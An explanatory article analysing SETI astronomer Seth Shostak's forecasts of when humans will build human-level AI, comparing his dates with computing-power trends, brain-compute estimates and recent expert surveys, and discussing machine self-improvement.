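# Seth Shostak's forecasts of human-built artificial intelligence

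## Who Seth Shostak is and when Shostak expects human-level AI

Seth Shostak (born 1943) is an American radio astronomer, writer and broadcaster, and the senior astronomer of the SETI Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Mountain View, California. Since about 2000 he has argued that humans will soon build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that most of the intelligence in the universe is therefore probably artificial. Shostak studied physics at Princeton and earned a doctorate in astrophysics at the California Institute of Technology. He then spent much of his career measuring the motions of galaxies with radio telescopes in the United States and the Netherlands, and also founded a computer animation company. With Molly Bentley he hosts Big Picture Science, a weekly radio show and podcast about new research. He follows AI from outside the field, and in several of his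 forecasts he repeats the predictions of people who work in it.

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, is the attempt to find other technological species, mostly by looking for artificial radio or laser signals. The astronomer Frank Drake ran the first experiment in 1960 by pointing an antenna in West Virginia at two nearby stars. Shostak described the current radio method in an essay for Caltech's alumni magazine. A large antenna feeds a receiver that monitors tens to hundreds of millions of channels at once, each one hertz wide. Software then looks for a very narrow-band signal, because natural emitters such as quasars and pulsars spread their energy across many frequencies. A real signal should also cross the sky at the same rate as the stars, unlike one from a local airport transmitter. Nobody has yet confirmed such a signal. In *Thinking Bigger About Life & the Universe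 with Seth Shostak*, an interview on the Modern CTO podcast, he estimated that perhaps a dozen people worldwide are searching.

Shostak thinks his colleagues neglect the question of what sort of thing would be sending the signal. In *Introduction* (2017), an editorial for a Cambridge University Press journal, he wrote that SETI researchers "seldom consider the nature of their prey". His own answer starts from human history, the only technological history anyone can inspect. Humans invented radio, then computers, and seem to be on the way to thinking machines. If other species follow the same course at roughly the same speed, a search that covers only Earth-like planets may be aiming at the wrong places. The date of human-level AI on Earth therefore matters to him in deciding where to point a telescope.

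Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do the range of mental work a person can. Shostak gives his most usable definition in *Could this be humanity's last century?* (2016), where he describes machines that can do the thinking for any white-collar job, "including all the ones at the top". Elsewhere he has talked about machines that beat humans on an IQ test, which is a much easier standard to meet. When the journalist Jennifer Abbasi asked him which kind of AI he meant, in *SETI's Seth Shostak on How, When, and Where We Will Meet Aliens*, he instead gave SETI's working definition, which counts something as intelligent if it can make a signal that we can pick up. These differences matter for comparing dates, since a machine could pass one of these tests many years before another.

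The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Writers on AI borrowed the word from mathematics, where, as The Daily Beast explained, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. The usage spread after a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The best-known predicted date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

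### The forecasts

In his earliest statements, Shostak gave no date for human-level AI. In *Living Machines*, an essay for a project called Cosmic Questions, he expected machines to equal and then quickly exceed humans in their ability "to reason, to create, to amuse". The essay is undated, but the Cosmic Questions conference took place in Washington in April 1999, so about 2000 is a reasonable guess. In December 2001, he said in *Interview with Seth Shostak* (Siduri, 2001) that machines would probably end up running the planet. He was more scornful about the timetable, saying that AI researchers kept predicting success just around the corner, but that it was a polygon with a lot of corners.

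Shostak was giving numerical forecasts by 2010. In August of that year, Marketplace (2010) reprinted his remark to BBC News that a species invents thinking machines within a few hundred years of inventing radio, and that humans will probably do so this century. *Looking for E.T.?*, a Space.com report from the same year on his paper for the journal *Acta Astronautica*, repeats the figure of a few hundred years. He told Abbasi it could take 10 to 200 years and ruled out only "never". Abbasi's interview is undated, but Shostak spoke of 2020 as still to come and said that the money had run out for the Terrestrial Planet Finder, a space telescope that NASA put off indefinitely in 2006. The interview therefore dates from between 2006 and 2019, and around 2010 seems most likely.

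Shostak's forecasts cluster most densely in 2016 and early 2017. In his January 2016 essay, he told readers to expect general AI before 2100. He conceded that they might quibble about this century, but asked whether they really doubted it would happen in the next thousand years. That September, at the Dent:Space conference in San Francisco, he allowed that it might take until 2250, but added, "It doesn't matter," for reasons that have to do with aliens rather than AI. The same month, Hot Air's *What if the aliens we're looking for are AI?* (2016) carried another remark, in which he gave the interval as "a couple of hundred years". His 2017 editorial gives "a century or two", and the Caltech essay gives two centuries from radio. The Caltech essay must date from the mid-2010s, since it mentions five decades of SETI and two decades of planet-hunting.

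Wall (2016), in *Electronic E.T.*, reports that Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for 2045, then quotes Shostak from the Dent:Space talk: "But maybe it takes to 2100". The "but" suggests that Shostak was answering an earlier date on stage, quite possibly 2045. However, Wall does not quote Shostak giving that date, and attributes the 2045 prediction to Kurzweil.

Most of the other short forecasts are also credited to people other than Shostak. Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reports a prediction from the 2015 Astrobiology Science Conference in Chicago that AGI would overtake humans in 20 to 50 years. It credits the prediction to AI researchers, and Shostak called his own talk "very speculative". In a 2021 Guardian article, he wrote that machines able to beat humans on an IQ test would emerge by mid-century, but he attributed that estimate to "researchers who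 work in AI", in a passage quoted by Futurism and IFLScience. The article was out by mid-June, when Stranger Dimensions' *Seth Shostak* (2021) summarized it. The "few decades" to true AI in *Looking for E.T.?* is the reporter's phrase, based on "some estimates".

The one exception is a forecast that Shostak credited to nobody else. In December 2014 he told Maddie Stone of Motherboard that a civilization with radio gets computers within fifty years, and then AI in probably another fifty to a hundred. (*Aliens are likely to be AI*, a mailing-list post that copied part of the article, gives the day as 19 December.) This implies a date for AI as early as any he borrowed from others.

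In his most recent statement, on the Fiction Science podcast in March 2026, Shostak said that a hundred years from now the most capable intelligence on Earth will be a machine. Alan Boyle wrote up the conversation in Cosmic Log's *AI could make alien contact easier for ‘Project Hail Mary’*.

Many of these figures are given as years after an invention, so the table converts them to calendar dates. It dates radio to 1900, the year Shostak used in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*, and the laser to 1960. It treats "a few hundred years" as 300.

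| Year | Source | Wording | Implied date | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Shostak, Cosmic Questions essay | "little reason to believe that it will not be realized" | None | Shostak |
| 2001 | Siduri | "they haven't done it yet" | None | Shostak |
| 2010 | BBC News, in Marketplace | "probably going to do that in this century" | By 2100 | Shostak |
| 2010 | *Looking for E.T.?* | "at most only a few hundred years away" | By about 2200 | Shostak |
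| About 2010 | Abbasi | "maybe 10 years, maybe 50, 100 or 200" (condensed) | 2020, 2060, 2110 or 2210 | Shostak |
| 2014 | Motherboard | "another fifty to a hundred years" after computers | 2000 to 2050 | Shostak |
| 2015 | Chicago talk, in Smithsonian magazine | "within the next 20 to 50 years" | 2035 to 2065 | AI researchers |
| Mid-2010s | Essay for Caltech magazine | "within two centuries" of radio | By 2100 | Shostak |
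| January 2016 | Shostak, "last century" essay | "before the year 2100" | By 2100 | Shostak |
| September 2016 | Dent:Space talk, in Wall | "2100, or 2150, or 2250" | 2100 to 2250 | Shostak |
| 2016 | Wall's own text | The "singularity" in 2045 | 2045 | Kurzweil |
| 2017 | Shostak, journal editorial | "within a century or two" of radio and lasers | 2000 to 2100 from radio; 2060 to 2160 from the laser | Shostak |
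| 2021 | Guardian article, in Futurism | "by mid-century" | About 2050 | AI researchers |
| 2026 | Fiction Science podcast, in Cosmic Log | "100 years from now" | By 2126 | Shostak |

Without the borrowed rows, the middle of this century nearly disappears. What remains is a range two and a half centuries wide, with 2100 as the year that comes up most. The Motherboard figure looks less like an outlier once one notices that its early end, 2000, had already gone by when Shostak gave it. He was describing how long a typical civilization takes, in round numbers, and probably did not stop to work out what they implied for this one. (Starting instead from 1945, his usual year for the computer, moves the range to 1995 to 2045.)

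The dates also show no drift in either direction. Shostak's figures from January and September 2016 differ from each other by more than his 2010 figure differs from either the Caltech essay's or the January one. A forecaster who followed the field closely might have revised the dates after each surprise. Most of the dates are also upper limits, worded as "within", "before" or "at most", so a forecast of general AI before 2100 doesn't mean it will take until the 2090s. Shostak doesn't put a number on his confidence in any of these statements. He uses words like "probably" and "likely", so averaging the dates into a "Shostak median" would be a mistake.

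His better-known forecast, about finding aliens, suggests that he habitually uses dates this way. Shostak told Abbasi that he had once estimated two dozen years until SETI detects a signal, based on the rising speed of the searches and other people's guesses at how many societies are broadcasting. He explained that he meant only that the search should succeed within a generation rather than in a thousand years. Still, he bet a cup of coffee on finding evidence by about 2025, and in the 2026 podcast he conceded that he owed Boyle the coffee. He said the forecast may have been wishful thinking, though he still thought of it as an extrapolation from how fast the equipment was improving. That failure doesn't count directly against his AI dates, since a search can get faster on schedule and still find nothing.

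### Since the arrival of chatbots

Shostak had been making statements about thinking machines for two decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and so far no later revision of his date for human-level AI has surfaced in print. The most likely place for one is a half-hour interview from May 2023 in Hello, Computer's *Episode 6* (2023), which circulates as audio and video and is part of a series about the sudden spread of AI. The Modern CTO interview, recorded after the James Webb Space Telescope had sent back its first pictures, contains no AI forecast and no mention of chatbots. In it, Shostak brought up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only to explain why SETI equipment keeps improving. He also suggested writing software to search telescope images for alien constructions.

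In 2025 Shostak spoke to Popular Mechanics about machines designing better machines, and IFLScience and Curiosmos both repeated his remarks. He gave no year for human-level AI in those remarks. Curiosmos has a line about AI leaping to superintelligence in "just a few decades", but that is the site's wording, not Shostak's.

Shostak did discuss present-day AI in the March 2026 podcast, saying that it would speed up the search for signals, and he described humanity as "just in the early days" of building machines that take over human tasks. In Boyle's account, he neither mentions chatbots nor says whether the last few years have changed his mind. His 2010 forecast of "this century" was about when thinking machines will first exist, while his newer forecast is about which kind of mind will be the most capable on Earth in 2126. The later date therefore doesn't show that he has pushed his forecast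 back by a generation, since the newer forecast would come true whether machines reached that point in 2030 or in 2120.

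## How Shostak gets from faster computers to thinking machines

Shostak explained his reasoning most fully to Abbasi. He said that computers double in speed every 18 months, so by 2020 most home computers would process bits as fast as a human brain, though this "doesn't mean that they are brains". He estimated that a machine able to take over Abbasi's job and write for Popular Science would follow after a further delay of 10 to 200 years. If the delay starts when the hardware is ready, as his wording suggests, human-level AI would arrive between 2030 and 2220. Counting from the interview instead moves both dates about ten years earlier. Shostak offered the delay as a guess, but readers can check the doubling time and the hardware date against published figures.

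### Moore's law and Kurzweil's curve

Moore's law began as an observation about components. In the mid-1970s, Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel noted that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Applying it to speed requires a further assumption. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasoned that electrons have less distance to travel in a smaller circuit, so the chip also runs twice as fast and its total computing power quadruples every two years, or doubles every 12 months. Shostak's figure of 18 months falls between the two, but he hasn't always used it. In remarks to The Debrief that IFLScience repeated, he cited Moore's law for a doubling "roughly every two years" in the speed of SETI searches. Over 20 years, speed grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every two years, 10,000-fold if it doubles every 18 months and a million-fold if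 it doubles every 12.

Kurzweil's own method doesn't depend on transistors. He calculated how many instructions per second $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the results curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The silicon chip was the fifth technology, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and a sixth technology to take over.

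In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he turned the curve into a formula:

`S = 10^(6 × 3.4^t − 11)`

Here S is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys, and t is the time since 1900 in centuries. The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 10,000 trillion calculations per second. The formula reaches that number around 2023 and the combined power of ten billion brains around 2049.

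Like Kurzweil, Shostak extends the growth of computing until it matches an estimate of the brain's power, but he uses a fixed doubling time and considers only hardware. Kurzweil also addressed software, which he called the more controversial part in Edge's *The Singularity*. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected brain scanners to double their resolution every year and working models of the brain to follow closely behind. Computers would then pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. Shostak knew this school of thought, as he and Bentley had taken their radio show to a Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The Big Picture Science blurb for that episode credits "many experts" with the view that laptops will be smarter than their owners within a few decades, but Shostak's own range for the delay ran to two centuries.

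### 2020 or 2040?

Shostak told Abbasi that home computers would match the brain in 2020, and Giant Freakin Robot's *You Will Shake Hands With An Alien Within 25 Years* reports the same year from one of his talks. *Looking for E.T.?* instead quotes him as saying that even consumer-grade computers will do so "by the year 2040". *ET machines sought by astronomer* also has this quotation, but it is the same Astrobio.net article on another site, so it can't confirm the date. By 2016 Shostak seems to have thought computers had already matched the brain, since *Electronic E.T.* summarizes his Dent:Space talk as saying that humans were already making fairly cheap devices with more computing power than a brain.

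2040 could be a misprint for 2020. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13 times in the 20 years between those dates, increasing by a factor of roughly 10,000. Reaching both dates from the same starting computer would require two very different estimates of the brain's computing power.

The roboticist Hans Moravec published figures that allow a check. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its circuits detect edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image ten times a second, or ten million detections per second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so he equated the retina with a computer running a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that circuitry,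 so he scaled up and rounded to 100 trillion instructions per second. He had already reached the same figure in *Power and Presence* (1998). The scaling is the weak point because it treats a gram of cortex as equivalent to a gram of retina.

Moravec also noted that a home computer in 2008 ran about 10 billion instructions per second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. If that speed doubled every 18 months, it would reach 2.6 trillion in 2020, about a fortieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain, and 26,000 trillion in 2040. Kurzweil put the brain at 20,000 trillion in the Edge piece and 10,000 trillion in the 2005 appendix, and a computer doubling at this rate would reach either figure shortly before 2040. The 2040 date may still be a misprint, but published numbers support it better than 2020.

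### Testing the 2020 date

Now that 2020 has passed, we can compare the hardware with the brain directly. The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power also dates from that year. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up what the brain's cells and connections do, another scales up from a well-understood part, as Moravec did, and a third works from the energy the brain uses. Carlsmith measured computing power in floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. He found anything from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion plausible, and thought 1,000 trillion would more likely than not be enough. He warned that the science is far from settled.

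The RTX 3080, a graphics card for gamers that Nvidia put on sale on September 17, 2020, is a good example of the hardware. CG Channel's *Nvidia unveils GeForce RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 GPUs* (2020) lists its speed as 29.8 trillion floating-point operations per second. Neowin gives the launch price as $699 and lists a speed of 238 trillion for the card's tensor cores, the circuits that handle the less precise arithmetic of neural networks. The table compares both speeds with the estimates. Its third column shows when Moravec's 2008 home computer would match each brain if its speed doubled every 18 months.

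| Brain estimate | Trillion operations per second | Match at 18 months per doubling | RTX 3080, ordinary arithmetic | RTX 3080, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10 | 2023 | 3 times the brain | 24 times the brain |
| Moravec | 100 | 2028 | 30% of the brain | 2.4 times the brain |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 1,000 | 2033 | 3% | 24% |
| Kurzweil, working copy of each brain region | 10,000 | 2038 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
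| Carlsmith, high end | 100,000 | 2043 | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| Kurzweil, every neuron and connection in detail | 10,000,000 | 2053 | 0.0003% | 0.002% |

Shostak's date was right for the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, and for Moravec's if one counts the tensor cores. It was too early for the others, for which the RTX 3080 was too slow by a factor of between four and several hundred thousand. The card is faster than the third column would suggest because it has 8,704 small processors working in parallel, while Moravec's figure for 2008 describes an ordinary processor. (His instructions and Carlsmith's operations aren't quite the same unit either, but the difference hardly matters given the spread in the brain estimates.) Kurzweil's formula was less accurate than Shostak's doubling time. It gives about 1,100 trillion calculations per second for a thousand dollars in 2020. The RTX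 3080 fell short of that by a factor of 20 to 30 in ordinary arithmetic and about three with the tensor cores, and its price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

Shostak also specified "most home computers", and most in 2020 had no such card, so on a strict reading the forecast failed under nearly every estimate in the table. Memory matters as well as speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in which the connection strengths alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes, a million times the memory of an RTX 3080.

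The home computer was probably the wrong machine to watch anyway. By 2020, as Carlsmith points out, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, could already do about 400,000 trillion operations per second, more than the top of his plausible range for the brain. Home computers reach brain-like speed only when it becomes cheap, which can be decades after it becomes possible. Training a modern AI system also takes far more computing power than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training an image classifier took a billion times as many operations as classifying a single picture. Shostak's argument included neither point, only a gap of unknown length between the hardware and the thinking machine.

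### Shermer's objection

Michael Shermer, a science writer and the publisher of Skeptic magazine, attended a later Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011 and came away inspired but skeptical. He wrote in Scientific American in January 2012 (*In the Year 9595*) that he grows suspicious whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in human history to happen within the prophet's own lifetime. He appealed to the Copernican principle, the rule of thumb that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special place or time. He said he would like, for once, to hear a futurist predict the event for 2525 or 7510.

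This fits Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and hopes to live to see 2045 and well beyond. It fits Shostak's AI forecasts less well, since he would be 157 in 2100, but it fits his forecasts about aliens better. He told Abbasi that, of some 10,000 human generations, hers would probably be the first to learn whether life on Earth is a miracle, which is the kind of claim Shermer distrusts.

The objection is only a starting point for an argument about dates. If nothing distinguished one generation from another, each would have a tiny chance of being the one to build thinking machines. But computers have existed for only a few generations, and their speed has grown enormously in that time. That is specific evidence that the present is unusual, and a general rule that no generation is special can't cancel it. A forecaster's wishes may be a good reason to check the argument twice, but they don't make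 the date wrong.

Shermer had his own forecast, that AI is "centuries away" from matching human intelligence, and a separate reason for it. He thought nobody could program a machine to do what a human mind does without first understanding minds. Biologists had mapped the entire nervous system of a tiny roundworm, yet the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that they had no idea how it thinks. Shermer's assumption turned out to be wrong because training, as Carlsmith describes it, converts computing power and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. Engineers built the language models of the 2020s this way, without first learning how the roundworm thinks. Kurzweil's route through brain scanning turned out to be unnecessary for the same reason.

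Shermer also asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, knew that it had won. Shostak's forecasts are about what machines can do, and better performance doesn't show whether a machine is self-aware.

### Both forecasts against the AI of late 2026

On that measure, "centuries" looks badly wrong less than 15 years later. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it with several other results from the same ten days, including two nearly simultaneous proofs in the theory of computation. The article still concludes that the singularity hasn't arrived, because people choose the problems, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. Stanford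 HAI's annual AI Index (2026) describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but that AI models mastered within months.

The mid-century forecast about IQ tests, which Shostak passed on from AI researchers in the 2021 article that Futurism quoted, has already come true. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found that recent models matched and sometimes exceeded highly capable people on the online Mensa Norway test and on offline tests. The offline scores matter because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. In 2026 a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 150 on the Mensa Norway test, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. Fewer than one person in 2,000 would score that high. In May, VentureBeat (2026) reported a lower score for the newer GPT-5.5, about 136, which is still far above the human average of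 100. That score came from a website that derives an IQ by averaging scores for four kinds of ability.

So the researchers' estimate was about 25 years too late. That error is weak evidence about Shostak's judgment, since the estimate wasn't his, and it doesn't settle when human-level AI will arrive. An IQ test consists of short puzzles with known answers. Shostak's standard, a machine that can do any white-collar job, is much harder to meet, and AI hasn't met it.

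The Forecasting Research Institute has put almost the same question to a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In the survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date is conditional, combining it with their 80% estimate gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

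Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. The panel's benchmark, professionals in the top tenth, lies between these two levels, so part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. But full AGI on Legg's timetable would arrive in the early 2030s, so the two forecasts also differ on the pace of progress.

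The recent record favors the faster one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the panel's own survey, for example, the public's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% success. A model passed that mark on May 8, before the survey had closed.

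Shostak's shortest delay, ten years from 2020, ends in 2030, which is later than Legg's date for minimal AGI and 20 years before the expert median. Most of his range lies after 2100, and the panel gave only a 20% chance that human-level AI would arrive that late or never.

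## How machine minds would outgrow biological ones

Shostak expects machines to spend very little time at the human level, whenever they reach it. Living things took far longer to get there. In his 2016 talk, which *Electronic E.T* covers, he contrasted machines with 4 billion years of Darwinian evolution, in which random variations arise and the useful ones spread. Evolution has no goal and is very slow on a human timescale. In an excerpt from *The Possibility of Life* (2023) that The Daily Beast published, Jaime Green points out that a baby from the people who painted the Lascaux caves would keep up with its friends if raised today.

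In his Cosmic Questions essay, Shostak imagined a machine that needs more memory and builds and inserts the circuitry itself, without waiting for natural selection. He called this Lamarckian evolution, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on changes they acquire during their lives. In the usual example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach leaves and has longer-necked young. Lamarck was wrong about giraffes, but a machine can pass its upgrades to the next one. The label fits only loosely, since the machine plans its changes and Lamarck's giraffe did not. In his 2017 editorial, Shostak left Lamarck out and wrote that our successors will engineer superior descendants "by design".

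Shostak describes machine self-improvement as a loop. People build a machine that can think, tell it to "invent something better than you are", build what it designs and give the new machine the same order. He told Siduri in 2001 that people would also feed the machine the Library of Congress and the British Museum, and that it would forget nothing. He was still describing the loop in 2025, when he told Popular Mechanics that each generation of machines could design the next, a remark quoted in *AI Aliens* (Spalding, 2025). According to *Looking for E.T.?*, each new machine would also start with everything its predecessor knew, though that is the reporter's wording.

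Inheritance may be a bigger advantage than it sounds. People already pass on what they learn, through speech and books, but every child has to start again from nothing and needs about 20 years to catch up. Engineers can copy a trained AI model exactly. (A new model with a different design usually still goes through its own training, so today's systems don't inherit quite as neatly as the reporter's phrase suggests.)

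Shostak told Green that "the most important thing we're doing in this century is inventing our successors". Paoletta reports much the same view in *SETI Astronomer Says Alien Robots Could Be Hiding In Space*. In 2001, Shostak said people would go through with it because of competition: "if you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it". The astronomer and historian Steven J. Dick generalizes this into what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or will fail to at its own peril. Green doubts that so much of history comes down to intelligence, and notes that technology is only one kind of cultural progress. But Shostak's version assumes less than Dick's, because a few rivals who each fear falling behind would be enough to keep the loop going.

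### The horse and the Maserati

In the 2016 talk, Shostak expected AI to connect with human bodies for a while before people gave up the biological part. He compared this to putting a four-cylinder engine in a horse to make it faster, then before long dropping the horse and building a Maserati.

In 2001, the car in Shostak's horse-and-car analogy was a Ferrari, and he had less patience with the idea of a human-machine hybrid. Siduri, who was looking forward to a brain implant, objected that in this case the horse is building the engine. Shostak replied that hybrid technologies never last very long and asked for an example of one that had. Siduri suggested television, as a cross between radio and the movies. Shostak said that television was just radio, then allowed that Siduri might be right. Someone else in the room called Shostak's question disingenuous, because people stop thinking of a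 successful hybrid as a hybrid.

Siduri's objection is better than the reply. An engineer who only wants speed has no use for the horse, but the horse has an interest in its own survival. People who add machine parts to themselves presumably want to go on existing too, and they could stop before a replacement that would take away something they care about. Shostak's comparison gives a reason to think that a pure machine would eventually outperform a hybrid, but it doesn't show that people would agree to become pure machines.

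Shostak has described two kinds of successors to biological humans without choosing between them. In one future, people merge with machines and then shed their bodies, so the successors are in some sense the same people. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed something similar in 1981, suggesting that humans might become electronic in about a hundred years and periodically trade in their bodies for new models. In the other future, people build separate machines, as in the self-improvement loop, and the successors are different beings.

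### Five years or thirty?

Shostak has given two figures for how long machines would take to advance from one human's intelligence to that of all humanity. In 2010 he said that once people build a machine with the intellectual capability of one human, "within five years, its successor is more intelligent than all humanity combined". He later told Green that the advance would take 30 years. Green seems to have written that passage in about 2021, since it describes 2023 as two years away.

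Both figures describe growth from one mind to roughly eight billion. Two multiplied by itself 33 times is 8.6 billion, so this takes just under 33 doublings:

`time per doubling = total time / log2(8,000,000,000) = total time / 32.9`

This growth would therefore require a doubling every 1.8 months to take five years, or every 11 months to take 30 years. At Shostak's usual rate for computer speed, a doubling every 18 months, it would take about 49 years.

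The two forecasts differ in how much they depend on machines improving themselves. The five-year figure is ten times faster than ordinary hardware growth as Shostak describes it, and makes sense only if machines greatly accelerate their own improvement. The 30-year figure requires almost no self-improvement. Kurzweil's formula goes from one human brain to ten billion in 26 years by extending past growth in computing. Shostak may have had a similar curve in mind when he spoke to Green, but he didn't explain either number, and Green says he "spitballed" the 30-year estimate, so there is little basis for calling the change a revision.

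Both figures also assume that minds add up the way processors do, which is doubtful. No number of guppies working together could prove a theorem. Some problems can be split among many people, but others depend on one person having the right idea. People also spend much of their effort communicating, and eight billion of them know mostly the same things. This overlap in knowledge supports Shostak's forecast, because a machine might outthink humanity with far less than eight billion times the power of one brain. But "all humanity combined" isn't a definite amount of intelligence, so nobody could say exactly when a machine had passed it.

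The claim could be read literally, as a headcount of eight billion artificial brains. On the figure that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, matching one brain takes just over four RTX 3080 graphics cards using their tensor cores, so eight billion would take about 34 billion cards. At the 2020 list price, the cards would cost more than $23 trillion, not counting memory, electricity or the rest of the computers. Chip factories take years to build, so a doubling every 1.8 months would have to come mostly from better software and better designs.

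### Can the loop keep going?

Shostak's comparison with biology suggests a reply to the common objection that machines can't improve themselves beyond the intelligence of their designers, since evolution produced people without having any intelligence. Modern AI offers a more direct reply, because training produces abilities that engineers couldn't have programmed. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and their engineers had no proof to give them. Still, a machine that surpasses its makers at mathematics might not surpass them at designing AI, which is the ability self-improvement requires.

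A harder objection to answer is that each improvement will be more difficult than the last. A smarter machine is better at finding improvements, but its predecessors will already have found the easy ones. Shostak assumes that the machine's greater ability will outweigh the added difficulty. The table shows how much depends on this assumption by comparing cases in which each of the 33 doublings takes 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

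| First doubling | All doublings equal | Each 10% longer | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months (Shostak, 2010) | 5 years | 33 years | 1.5 years |
| 11 months (Shostak to Green) | 30 years | 200 years | 9 years |
| 18 months (Shostak's rate for computer speed) | 49 years | 330 years | 15 years |

If each doubling is 10% slower than the last, the five-year forecast becomes about 30 years and the 30-year forecast becomes two centuries. If each is 10% faster, even the ordinary hardware rate reaches the same level in 15 years. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but such small changes affect the result more than the difference between Shostak's two figures does.

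The history of computing doesn't show which row or column is right. Kurzweil's data show growth accelerating over the twentieth century, but in 2020 the RTX 3080 fell well short of what his formula predicted. People did most of the designing in both periods, so neither is a good test of what happens when machines take over that work.

By 2026 AI could do a substantial part of the work of building AI. Much of that work is programming, and by May a model could complete most software tasks that take a person three hours. AI contributed even more to mathematics that year, although people chose the problems and interpreted the output. This fits the early stage of Shostak's loop, in which people still give the orders and build the results. None of these findings measures how much AI has shortened the time between generations of AI, which we would need to know to choose between 1.8 months and 18.

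### Frank's doubts about thinking

The astrophysicist Adam Frank has a more basic objection. *Coming up* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2026), a preview of a public radio program in Rochester, New York, introduced him in October 2026 as an astrobiologist who doubts that AI can think and finds most conversations about AI misguided. In *Why organisms are more than machines*, Frank says there are technical reasons to doubt that a superintelligence will emerge soon, but that the deeper issue is what separates life from everything else. Even the simplest cell, unlike a rock, works constantly to stay alive. If intelligence depends on that kind of activity, faster computers wouldn't produce it and Shostak's loop wouldn't start.

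Shostak had answered this sort of argument in 2001, when he said he saw no reason why a machine couldn't think, unless there was something magical about a brain, which looked to him like "a slow speed computer operating in salt water". He was stating the opposite view more than arguing for it, since Frank could deny that the brain is a computer without believing in magic.

Masley (2026) replies more carefully in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two things that people call consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it feels like to be someone. Access consciousness means that information in one part of a mind is available to many other parts. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, current models can reproduce the kind of access they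 need. He leaves open whether there is anything it feels like to be an AI.

AI could also think differently from people. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. That difference is a good reason to distrust any scale that measures machine intelligence in human minds, as both of Shostak's speed forecasts do. It's a weaker reason to doubt the loop itself, which requires only a machine that can design a better machine, whether or not Frank would call that thinking. His point about living things would matter more if the machine had to want to improve, but in Shostak's version people tell it to.

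### Pets

Shostak gave one of his oldest accounts of what would happen to people, and his fullest, in the 2001 interview. Once a machine had absorbed all the world's data, he expected people to voluntarily let it run the world, "or some part of the world", because otherwise a rival might do so first. He found this "sort of discouraging", since it would make humans "second-class entities", but he didn't expect the machines to exterminate anyone. Nobody deliberately kills a goldfish for being less intelligent, he said, so perhaps people would become pets, which was "comforting, probably". "You can worry about that if you want", he told Siduri, but the real point was that machines could travel to the stars.

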